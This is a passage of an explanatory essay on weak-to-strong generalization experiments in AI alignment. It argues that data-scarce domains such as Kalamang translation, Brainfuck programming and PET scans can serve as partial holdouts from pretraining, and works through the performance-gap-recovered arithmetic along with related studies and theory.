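# Data-scarce domains as partial holdouts from pretraining

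## What are partial holdouts for?

A partial holdout is a task that is mostly, but not entirely, absent from the text a language model was trained on. Examples include translating into a language with a few hundred speakers and programming in a language that hobbyists use for fun. Such tasks are useful for one experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. To study whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than they are, researchers have a small model supervise a large one. The results may make the method look better than it is, since the large model has usually been trained on a great deal of human work on the task being tested. Partial holdouts are an inexpensive way to reduce that problem.

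A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions on a huge corpus of web pages, books and computer code. Nobody marks which texts are true or useful. The model acquires grammar, facts, arithmetic and chess openings because all of these help with prediction. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers continue training the pretrained model on examples of one job, each labeled with the desired answer. For example, a model fine-tuned on science questions with proposed answers marked right or wrong learns to judge science answers.

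In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a core method behind chat assistants, people supply those labels by comparing a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a public announcement of a research programme, gives the example of a future model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code, which even expert programmers would struggle to understand. People would then be weak supervisors, and their labels would probably be wrong most often where the model's work was hardest.

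### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody could test this directly in 2023 because there was no superhuman model to supervise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the announcement, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment starts with a task that has a dataset and a score, and it has three steps.

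1. Create the weak supervisor. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for one part of the dataset, then let it predict the answers for another part. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
2. Train the strong student. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. It gets no correct ones.
3. Find the strong ceiling. Fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do the task under good supervision.

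All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against correct answers. The outcome is a fraction, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly and so also scored 60%, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The denominator, here 20 points, is the strong model's latent advantage, meaning how much better it can do on the task than the weak supervisor. PGR doesn't measure the size of this advantage, so it would also be 0.5 if the supervisor scored 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 62%.

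Training pushes a student model to reproduce its labels, errors included, so it is not obvious that the student should ever beat them. Burns and colleagues had reason to hope it could, because the weak labels do not have to teach the large model anything new. If pretraining has already given it the ability, the labels only need to indicate which ability the trainers want. EleutherAI, a research group that reproduced the effect with openly available models, explains this in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a much stronger prior on the truth. In EleutherAI's replication, an 8-billion-parameter student beat a half-billion-parameter supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was any room for improvement.

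The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For the headline comparison the supervisor was a small model roughly as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and the student was GPT-4. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. (An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%.)

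Results were mixed on chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on the language tasks. The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result because RLHF depends on reward models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems.

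These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat-preference task with two small open models, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. However, the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement on the production model Claude Sonnet 4.

### Pretraining leakage

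Burns and colleagues list several ways their stand-in differs from the real problem. One of these, pretraining leakage, is relevant to partial holdouts. It occurs when the strong model has already seen humans perform the test task, directly or in another form, during pretraining. Their example is SciQ, a dataset of simple science questions. They thought it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data included similar questions, perhaps in forum threads or with slightly different framing.

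The chess task has the same problem, more visibly. The pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, well above casual level. Predicting the moves in these games is close to finding the best move in a puzzle, although the move somebody played may not be the best one. In some cases, a large model trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse on the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

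A model could not have acquired a superhuman skill by imitating people, because by definition nobody has written out competent examples of it. The skill would have to come from another source, such as reinforcement learning or patterns in the data that no human author had noticed. Burns and colleagues call such a skill latent, and they expect latent skills to be harder to draw out than skills learned by imitation.

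The SciQ case shows how this could make the published results too optimistic. To predict forum threads and textbooks well, a model needs some internal representation of the answer a knowledgeable person would give. Pretraining on enough of them makes that representation salient, meaning easy to elicit. The weak labels agree with it on most questions, so fine-tuning only has to connect the labels to an existing representation. The student then does better than its supervisor on the questions the supervisor got wrong, and PGR is high. But that PGR measures how easily noisy labels can elicit a familiar human performance. With a superhuman skill, there may be no ready-made representation to connect to, and the most familiar related one could well be of the ordinary human answer, including its mistakes.

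Some of the original results fit this account. On seven representative language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with putting five worked examples in the prompt. For the largest models, prompting was competitive on many of the tasks, so the skills were easy to elicit. They conjectured that leakage inflates prompting results more than fine-tuning results, so the main experiments would be less affected. They left that conjecture for later work.

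The same worry applies to related research. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tests whether models trained only on easy questions can answer hard ones, and reports that they close 70–100% of the gap between an untrained baseline and a model trained on hard questions. It lists as a limitation that the models may have been reciting memorised answers to the hard questions. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on Anthropic's agents, say they made sure that memory of pretraining data would not be enough to solve their datasets. This sensible precaution covers only part of the problem, because a model that has never seen the test questions may still have read thousands of discussions in which people judge answers of the same kind.

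Weak-to-strong generalization appears to depend heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students beat their supervisors only when built from later snapshots, and the change resembled a phase transition. Their mathematical model suggests why. It treats the pretraining data as having one dominant direction, **v**, in a high-dimensional space, and the task as having its own direction, **v**\*. The quantity ρ = |**v** · **v**\*| measures how well the two align. In the model, a student that starts from random parameters makes almost no progress on a hard task, even with correct labels. If ρ is large enough, pretraining places the student near the right solution, and training on imperfect labels can then move it closer until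 the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

This is a drastic simplification of a language model, but it shows that the effect requires some overlap between pretraining and the task. An experimenter who removed all of that overlap would have nothing left to study. Neither the snapshots nor the mathematics can distinguish leakage, which is overlap that comes from examples of people doing the task, from overlap that comes from more general knowledge.

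There is also direct evidence that a student can outdo its supervisor without leakage. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested this on images, with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. The student was a DINO model, which learns from images without labels, so its pretraining included no examples of image classification. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The better of two DINO models scored 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, for a PGR of about 0.42. This was one small experiment in computer vision, though, and it doesn't show how much of the 50% on language tasks came from leakage.

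### Tasks the student has barely met

The obvious solution is to remove the task from the pretraining data and retrain the large model, but few researchers can afford to. They could instead train smaller models on filtered text, use models whose data stops at an early date, or invent new tasks. The simplest alternative is to keep the existing model and switch to a task from a scarce domain, meaning a subject on which the pretraining data contains little text because people wrote or released little.

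In machine learning, a holdout is data that researchers keep out of training so that they can test on it later. A data-scarce domain is a holdout by accident, and only a partial one because the corpus contains some examples of the task. Four kinds of scarce domain come up repeatedly.

Low-resource languages are the most familiar data-scarce domain. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) describes Kalamang, a recently documented language of Indonesia, as unseen by language models. But the label "low-resource" also covers languages that appear in pretraining data, such as Nepali and Guarani, both of which the paper tests too.

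Data on a niche scientific subfield can be scarce even when the wider field, such as biology, is well documented. *FishNet++* (2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that handles both text and images, could match the common and scientific names of fish, using a list of 35,133 species. The model got 3.6% right, compared with 40.0% on the same task with a standard bird dataset. *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) found a similar decline from everyday classification schemes to specialist ones. It attributes this to specialist knowledge being scarce on the internet and so less likely to reach the pretraining data. That explanation is inferred from low scores, which can also occur because a task is hard.

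There is plenty of proprietary text, but its owners keep it private. *SWE-Bench Pro*, a software engineering test by Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), includes 276 problems from 18 codebases that they bought from startups. The researchers publish the scores but, for legal reasons, not the code.

The last kind is the rare formal system, meaning a programming language, logic or notation with exact rules and very few users. Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward programming language with eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) counted 2,028 public GitHub repositories tagged Brainfuck, against 684,596 for Python. In principle, any algorithm that runs in Python can run in Brainfuck, so an experimenter can hold the problem fixed and change only how familiar the language is.

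Experiments in these domains require no new pretraining. An experimenter takes two existing models and needs only the three fine-tuning runs described above, each of which took less than two hours for the small models that Wen and colleagues chose. The main expense is labeling, because the strong ceiling and the final test both need correct answers, and subjects with little text also tend to have few people qualified to mark answers.

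One reason these domains are only partial holdouts is residual exposure, meaning the material on the domain that the model did see in pretraining. Brainfuck still has two thousand repositories. Kalamang has a dictionary from 2020, a 500-page grammar from 2022 and more than 3,000 sentences with English translations, any of which a web crawl could have collected. Outsiders usually cannot check what a model saw. Sharma and Chopra count repositories because the developers of leading closed models do not open their training data to inspection. Another reason is transfer, meaning ability on one subject that comes from training on a different one. A model that has never seen a startup's private code has still seen the programming languages it is written in and a vast number of public projects that solve similar problems.

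Scarcity is also uneven within a single domain. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) reports how accurately five models answered questions about species on the Red List, the international inventory of extinction risk. Average accuracy was 62.3% for vertebrates and 45.8% for fungi. The models were weak on the conservation questions, but on where a species belongs in the biological classification, their accuracy was between 87.5% and 95.6% for every group, including fungi. An experimenter who chose fungi as a holdout because of the low average would be withholding facts about threats and extinction risk, and hardly anything about classification.

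## What has to be missing from pretraining?

A task can be unseen in several senses. If the task is identifying birds in photographs, one model's pretraining data may contain no birds, another's may contain millions of photographs of unnamed birds, and a third's may contain millions of photographs of named birds but none from the test. The test could be called unseen for all three models, but the third was trained on millions of examples of the task.

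It helps to separate five things that a pretraining corpus may or may not supply. In the bird example they would be:

1. Raw material of the domain: photographs of birds, named or not.
2. Facts and rules: a field guide that describes each species' beak and plumage.
3. Demonstrations: photographs with the right species in the caption.
4. Judgements of good and bad work: a forum thread in which someone explains that the supposed raven is a crow.
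5. General skills that transfer: the ability to pick out an object from its background, learned from pictures of everything else.

General skills differ from the others because no particular document contains them. Deleting every picture of a bird, for example, would not remove the skill. Demonstrations and judgements can also overlap. In SciQ, as Burns and colleagues used it, the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, so a demonstration of the task is also a judgement.

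Research on benchmark contamination, where test data gets into training data, already makes some of these distinctions. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos et al., 2023) distinguishes exposure to a dataset's labels, to its original text without labels, and to the guidelines that told annotators how to label it. Exposure to the test labels is the worst case and invalidates an experiment completely. But guidelines also help a model, and they can be public when the data is not. For example, the ACE05 dataset requires a paid licence, while anyone can find its guidelines online.

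A training example can help a model solve a test problem even when the two are worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such examples in the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and in 1% of its pretraining data. They found them for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they used from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

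They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked solutions to reworded versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. Fine-tuning on the corpus texts most similar to MuSR made almost no difference. This suggests that worked solutions provide something that related text lacks, though the comparison is a little unfair because even the most similar texts contained nothing like a MuSR puzzle.

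The table below is a rough inventory for one task from each of the four kinds of scarce domain. The niche science example is PET, a medical scan that shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The model in that row was pretrained on everyday photographs. The proprietary example is Burns and colleagues' reward modelling task, which used private comparisons of ChatGPT answers. Most entries are estimates based on what is publicly available.

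| Task | Raw material | Facts and rules | Demonstrations | Judgements | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Kalamang into English | Little: a few thousand sentences | A dictionary and a long grammar | Little: translations of those sentences | Almost none | Much: translation between other languages |
| Finding tumours on PET scans | Little or none | None | Little or none | None | Some: edges, shapes, textures |
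| Predicting which ChatGPT answer a person preferred | Much: public questions, answers and dialogues | Some: advice on writing good answers | Some: public votes and reviews | The same, because the task is to judge | Much |
| Programming in Brainfuck | Little: about 2,000 repositories | Nearly all: eight commands | Little: the same repositories | Little | Much: algorithms in other languages |

Every domain in the table has some material in pretraining. Even with little Brainfuck data, pretraining can cover the language's rules well because they fit in a paragraph. The ChatGPT task withholds the least, only the private comparisons, but its PGR was low. That is poor evidence that withholding judgements lowers PGR, because the task differs from the others in many ways. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the low score as an open question.

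### Chess: demonstrations without answers

The chess task shows how much a model can learn from demonstrations alone. The games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher, and were recorded as lists of moves without labels for the best ones. Burns and colleagues wrote each test puzzle in the same format, listing the moves that led to the position, and the model had to supply the next move.

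So the model had the raw material, a vast number of demonstrations, and the rules, at least as far as legal games reveal them. Only judgements were missing, and only partly. The 1800 cutoff is itself a judgement, since it selects the games of better players. The web text in the corpus probably also included annotated games and discussions of puzzles, although Burns and colleagues don't describe any.

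As a result, the models could solve many puzzles zero-shot, without fine-tuning or worked examples. Zero-shot accuracy rose with model size, and Burns and colleagues call it a strong baseline. Some students fell short of it, but PGR doesn't show this because its formula doesn't include zero-shot accuracy. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling model 60%. The PGR is a respectable 0.5. But if the large model could already solve 45% before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning on the weak labels lowered its accuracy.

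Even correct labels can do some damage of this kind. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the right answers to easy puzzles only. These models beat their zero-shot scores across the whole test set, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as before or slightly worse. The most likely explanation is that the game records had already taught the models most of what they could do on hard positions, and that training on easy ones shifted them towards easy-puzzle play.

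Chess is a poor holdout, though an experimenter who searched the corpus only for puzzle solutions might have concluded it was a good one. The chess results also complicate the leakage objection, because PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors despite the extensive exposure to chess in pretraining. Seeing a task done well gives a model the ability, but weak labels can still fail to elicit it.

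### Images: raw material without labels

Burns and colleagues' image experiment withheld much more from pretraining. The task was to assign photographs to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, had learned from labeled photographs. The strong models were trained with DINO, a self-supervised method introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021).

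DINO trains a network without category names, using two copies of it. Each training step runs different crops of the same photograph through the copies and updates the first copy so that its output better matches the second's. The second copy is a running average of the first. Two further adjustments stop the copies from matching by giving the same output for every picture. The network learns to produce similar outputs for pictures with similar content, because that makes different crops of one scene easy to match.

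To create the students, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label ImageNet's validation images. They left the DINO networks unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a single layer that converts a network's output into a choice of category. They used 40,000 images for training and the other 10,000 for testing. The better of the two students was a vision transformer, ViT-B/8. The other, built on ResNet-50, an older kind of network, reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%. With AlexNet's 56.6% as the supervisor's score, the two PGRs are:

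$$\text{ResNet-50: } \frac{60.7 - 56.6}{63.7 - 56.6} = \frac{4.1}{7.1} \approx 57.7\%$$

$$\text{ViT-B/8: } \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%$$

(Burns and colleagues report the first as 57.8%, presumably because they used unrounded scores.) The transformer gained more points over its supervisor, but the gap was much larger, so it recovered a smaller share of it.

These PGRs depend on modest ceilings. Caron and colleagues had trained linear classifiers on the same two kinds of DINO network using ImageNet's full training set of over a million labeled images, and reached 75.3% and 80.1%. With those scores as ceilings, the PGRs would be only about 22% and 32%. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because the students had just 40,000 labels. Still, the networks contained a good deal of usable information that training on either the weak labels or the small set of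 correct ones failed to extract.

### How far does the image result answer the leakage objection?

No labels leaked into pretraining in this experiment, but pretraining on the unlabeled photographs had already taught the networks much of what they needed to classify images. Caron and colleagues tested this by comparing each new image with labeled ones and letting the 20 with the most similar network outputs vote on its category. Without any classifier training, the transformer got 77.4% right and the ResNet-50 67.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The networks already placed pictures of the same category close together, so the labels were needed mostly to name existing groups.

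Those groups partly reflect human choices. ImageNet's creators started from English nouns. They filtered out categories that were too obscure, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes, then searched Flickr and other sites for matching photographs. Crowd workers confirmed that each picture contained the named object, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains. DINO never received the names, but it learned from images that people had used those names to collect.

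This curation makes a measurable difference. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) point out that learning from ImageNet without labels is not completely "self-supervised", because people chose the images and balanced the categories. They pretrained a ResNet-50 with a method similar to DINO on about 95 million less curated Flickr photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 65.3%, compared with 74.3% after pretraining on ImageNet itself. Some of that drop may be due to subject matter rather than curation as such, since Flickr users photograph faces and landscapes more often than ImageNet subjects such as Bedlington terriers.

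The composition of the photographs also helps. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) notes that an ImageNet picture usually shows one object near the centre, so two random crops tend to show parts of the same object. Learning to match crops therefore teaches a network to recognise objects. Labels also influenced the choice of method. According to *DINOv2* (2023), which describes DINO's successor, researchers developed most methods of this type while checking their progress against ImageNet validation scores.

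None of this amounts to showing the model demonstrations, and 65.3% from loosely curated pictures is still very good, so the experiment remains evidence that students can beat their supervisors without leakage. It provides much less evidence about superhuman skills. People have separate words for zebras and teapots partly because the two look different, so a network that learns good visual features will probably separate them without being trained to. Examples of a concept that no human has grasped might not form a distinct group in this way, and weak labels would then have to help teach the concept instead of just naming a group the network had already formed.

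### When the raw material is missing too

A more basic difference between the image experiment and a scarce domain is the amount of unlabeled data. DINO was trained without labels, but on over a million relevant photographs. A model trained on almost no Kalamang lacks both translations and the untranslated text from which it might have learned the language's patterns.

Unlabelled text can matter a lot. In their reward modelling task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the large model before the usual training to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10–20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. They acknowledge that some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text also included demonstrations of good answering.

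PET scans allow a cleaner comparison. *DINOv2 for PET* (De Maeyer, Brackenier and colleagues, 2026) compares three image models with similar architectures, all pretrained without labels. One learned from 142 million everyday images, another from 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and the third from 16,776 PET images. The paper keeps all three models fixed and trains the same small classifier on top of each.

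With a tenth of the available labels, the PET model was the best of the three at telling normal scans from abnormal ones, leading by 0.055 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all the labels, the three models performed about equally. At outlining tumours, the PET model beat each of the other two in all 30 comparisons. The labels were correct, so this wasn't a weak-to-strong experiment, and the models received their images in slightly different formats. But a small amount of suitable pretraining data helped more than a vast amount of unsuitable data, particularly when labels were scarce.

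General skills can make up for some of the missing domain data. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv3, a newer model trained only on natural images, beat specialist medical models on several tasks but did noticeably worse on PET, electron microscopy and pathology slides. De Maeyer and colleagues suggest that PET is hard for such models because it records the body's activity, whereas photographs, X-rays and CT scans all show structure. If so, how much transfers depends on what the new domain has in common with familiar ones, and an experimenter can't infer this from the domain's rarity.

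A poor result in a scarce domain is hard to interpret. The student may have failed because it had never seen the task done, which is what the experimenter wanted to study, or because it had never learned to read the material.

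## Why would scarcity shrink the strong student's advantage?

Weak labels work best when they elicit an ability the student already has from pretraining. A model that had read almost no Kalamang would have to learn how to judge Kalamang translations from the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would copy its supervisor, and its PGR would be 0.

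Weak labels can elicit little from a model that knows little about a domain, and its strong ceiling is lower. But scarcity also lowers the supervisor's score, since both models usually learn from similar corpora. The latent advantage shrinks only if the ceiling falls by more than the supervisor's score. It has to shrink in the extreme case where both models know nothing about the domain and learn nothing from their labels, because both then score about 50% on a yes/no task with balanced answers, whatever their size.

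### The arithmetic of a shrinking gap

PGR can hide this change completely. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 60%, 70% and 80% in a familiar domain, and 52%, 54% and 56% in a scarce one. PGR is 0.5 in both, but the second figure is far less reliable. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* test items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two independent scores near 50% on 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is

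$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. In the scarce domain, the student's 2-point lead over its supervisor is smaller than that. In the familiar domain, its 10-point lead is almost five standard errors.

The error in PGR itself depends on all three scores. If their errors are independent and small compared with the gap *D* between ceiling and supervisor, then

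$$\text{SE(PGR)} \approx \frac{1}{D}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{student}}^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_{\text{supervisor}}^2}$$

where each σ is the standard error of one score. With 1,000 items this comes to about 0.09 in the familiar domain and 0.48 in the scarce one. The 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67 in the familiar domain, and from about −0.4 to 1.4 in the scarce one, which covers everything from total failure to complete success. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes a well-measured gap, and a 4-point gap is less than two standard errors from zero.

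The experimenter would need about 30,000 test items in the scarce domain to match the precision of the familiar result, but Kalamang has little more than 3,000 translated sentences.

Giving all the models the same test makes comparisons somewhat more precise. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the items, the standard error of the difference in their scores falls from 2.2 points to about 1.4. But results also vary between training runs, and extra test items don't reduce that variation.

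### Why the gap can widen before it shrinks

The latent advantage need not fall steadily as a domain gets scarcer. The scores below are invented, for a yes/no task.

| Who knows the domain? | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Latent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Only the strong model | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Both models | 85% | 92% | 7 points |

The gap is widest in the middle row, so moving from a domain that both models learned in pretraining to a somewhat scarcer one could increase the strong student's advantage. The advantage would shrink only once the domain was too scarce for the strong model to have learned it either.

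Controlled experiments provide evidence that model size can matter this much. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then tested them on facts such as a person's birthplace. With the share of biographies held fixed, models below a critical size learned almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger ones got more than 60% right. More training barely helped the small models. One with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

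Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its prediction error most by using its capacity for common patterns in web text, and storing a rare fact is worthwhile only once the model has capacity left over. In their theory, the lowest frequency at which a model of size *M* learns a fact is proportional to $1/M^{\alpha+1}$, where α describes how quickly prediction error on web text falls as models grow. They measured an exponent of about 1.15 on the biographies, compared with a predicted 1.28.

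The measured exponent gives a rough idea of how wide the middle case might be. In EleutherAI's replication, the student was 16 times the size of its supervisor. If the exponent held for those models, the student would learn facts up to about $16^{1.15} \approx 24$ times rarer than the rarest its supervisor could learn. Only the student would know the facts within that range. A real domain contains facts of many frequencies and difficulties, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, so the average score on it would probably change more smoothly than in their experiments.

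A useful experiment also needs more than a wide gap, because a supervisor that barely knows the domain produces labels only slightly better than chance. Suppose the student already has the right concept and the supervisor's errors are random. If 60% of the labels are correct, about 225 labels are enough to distinguish the concept from a coin flip by three standard errors. If 52% are correct, it takes about 5,600. The best domain for an experiment may therefore be one that the supervisor knows a little about and the student knows well.

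### Can a larger model learn faster instead?

A strong model could keep an advantage even in a domain absent from its pretraining data, because the strong ceiling also includes what the model learns from the correct labels during fine-tuning. Larger models may need fewer labels to learn the same thing. When Burns and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was poor for most model sizes but rose sharply for the largest. But the tasks were familiar, so the examples may only have brought out something the largest models had already learned.

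This kind of advantage would be hard to recover with weak labels. A fast learner may learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the errors, as quickly as it would learn the domain from correct labels. The student could then have a large latent advantage in a scarce domain but a low PGR. Burns and colleagues did find that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. But those students had prior knowledge that conflicted with the errors, and a student in a scarce domain might not.

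### A mathematical model of the head start

Of the theories discussed here, the one by Yao and colleagues deals most directly with what pretraining contributes. In their model, an input **x** is a list of *d* random numbers, and the inputs vary more in the dominant direction, **v**, than in any other. Statisticians call this spiked Gaussian data, and its covariance is

$$\Sigma = I + \lambda\,\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

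Here *I* is the equal variation in all directions and λ is the extra variation along **v**. The correct label for **x** is $f(\mathbf{v}^{*\top}\mathbf{x})$, where **v**\* is the task's direction. The function *f* is deliberately difficult, with no simple trend that a learner starting from scratch could follow. The alignment coefficient ρ runs from 0, if **v** and **v**\* are unrelated, to 1, if they match exactly.

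The student is also a direction, **w**. Pretraining sets it to the direction in which the data varies most, which is close to **v** if there is enough data. Fine-tuning then adjusts **w** one example at a time to match the labels of a supervisor whose direction is partly wrong.

Weak labels reliably help only when the student's direction **w** is inside an "effective region" around the true direction **v**\*, where **w** · **v**\* ≥ τ for some threshold τ. Inside this region, training moves the student towards **v**\*, apart from a limited error caused by the supervisor's bias. A random starting direction has a correlation with **v**\* of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000, so it almost certainly falls outside. Pretraining puts the student inside if λ is large enough to detect and ρ is high enough.

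For a student that starts inside the region, Yao and colleagues prove a limit on its expected error after *T* training steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_T-\mathbf{v}^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; a_T\,(2-2\tau) \;+\; (1-a_T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right) + \text{a small term}, \qquad a_T=\left(1-\frac{\delta\mu}{d}\right)^{T}$$

The left side is the squared distance between the student and the truth, which is 0 for a perfect student and 2 for one whose direction is unrelated to the task. The weight $a_T$ starts at 1 and shrinks with training, so the limit moves from 2 − 2τ, the squared distance at the edge of the region, towards the floor in the large brackets. One part of the floor is noise from learning one example at a time, which depends on the step size δ and on *G*, a cap on the size of the updates. The other part comes from the supervisor's bias, φ. Both parts shrink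 as μ, the strength of the pull towards the truth, increases. The small term vanishes as *d* grows.

Scarcity could enter this model through λ or ρ, and either way its effect would be abrupt. The condition for detecting the dominant concept is

$$\lambda > \sqrt{\frac{1+\tau^2}{\alpha\,(1-\tau^2)}}$$

where α is now the number of pretraining examples per dimension. If τ is 0.7 and α is 1, λ has to exceed about 1.7. With a tenth of the data, it has to exceed about 5.4. The model's corpus has just one prominent concept, however, while a real corpus has a vast number, and those of a scarce domain would be among the faintest.

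The bound doesn't prove that the student beats its supervisor, because the supervisor may be in the effective region too. Yao and colleagues compare the two in simulations, with a supervisor whose correlation with the truth is 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or higher did better than the supervisor, but they were closer to the truth from the start. A student that started at 0.4 is a more convincing case, because it began further from the truth than its supervisor and, at a suitable learning rate, finished closer.

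The simulations also suggest that the proof is very conservative. In three worked examples, the proof guarantees an effective region extending only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth, whereas the region in the simulations reached about 50 degrees.

### Evidence from pretraining snapshots

Yao and colleagues tested 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B supervised them. The models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would find more helpful, or which was more harmless. Each task had 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 with weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

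Students built from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their supervisor, which stayed the same throughout. With later snapshots, the students' accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. The first 15 cover only about 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved snapshots very frequently at the start. An early snapshot of the larger model may have learned less than its supervisor, leaving no latent advantage to recover.

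Yao and colleagues also measured how linearly decodable each task was by training a linear probe to predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. The table compares probe accuracy with the model's loss (a standard measure of how badly it predicts text) as predictors of the student's accuracy over the first 50 snapshots. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

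| Model and task | R² with probe accuracy | R² with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of four cases. It learns from correct labels, so it approximates the strong ceiling with little compute, and the correlation between its accuracy and the student's fits the idea that weak labels work better when there is more to elicit. But the two accuracies would be correlated anyway, because both rose early in pretraining and then levelled off.

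A probe can also miss some of the information in a model. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though many of those labels were wrong.

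The snapshot experiment is only indirect evidence about scarce domains. It varies the total amount of pretraining, and it covers only two preference tasks. An early snapshot lacks both general language ability and knowledge of the task, whereas a modern model that has read almost no Kalamang still has strong general ability. A better test would remove the student's knowledge of one task and keep its other abilities intact, as some experiments have tried to do.

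### Partial knowledge of a task

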